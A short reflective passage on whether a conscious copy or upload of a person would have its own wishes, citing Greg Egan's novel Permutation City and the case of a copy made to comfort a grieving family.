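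A conscious copy would have wishes of its own. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, uploads tend to kill themselves when they realise they are copies. A copy of a devoted father might be glad to look after the children, but it might also grieve for the body and life it remembered. Unlike a diary, a copy made to comfort a family might not want that role, so the person making it has to consider its wishes.
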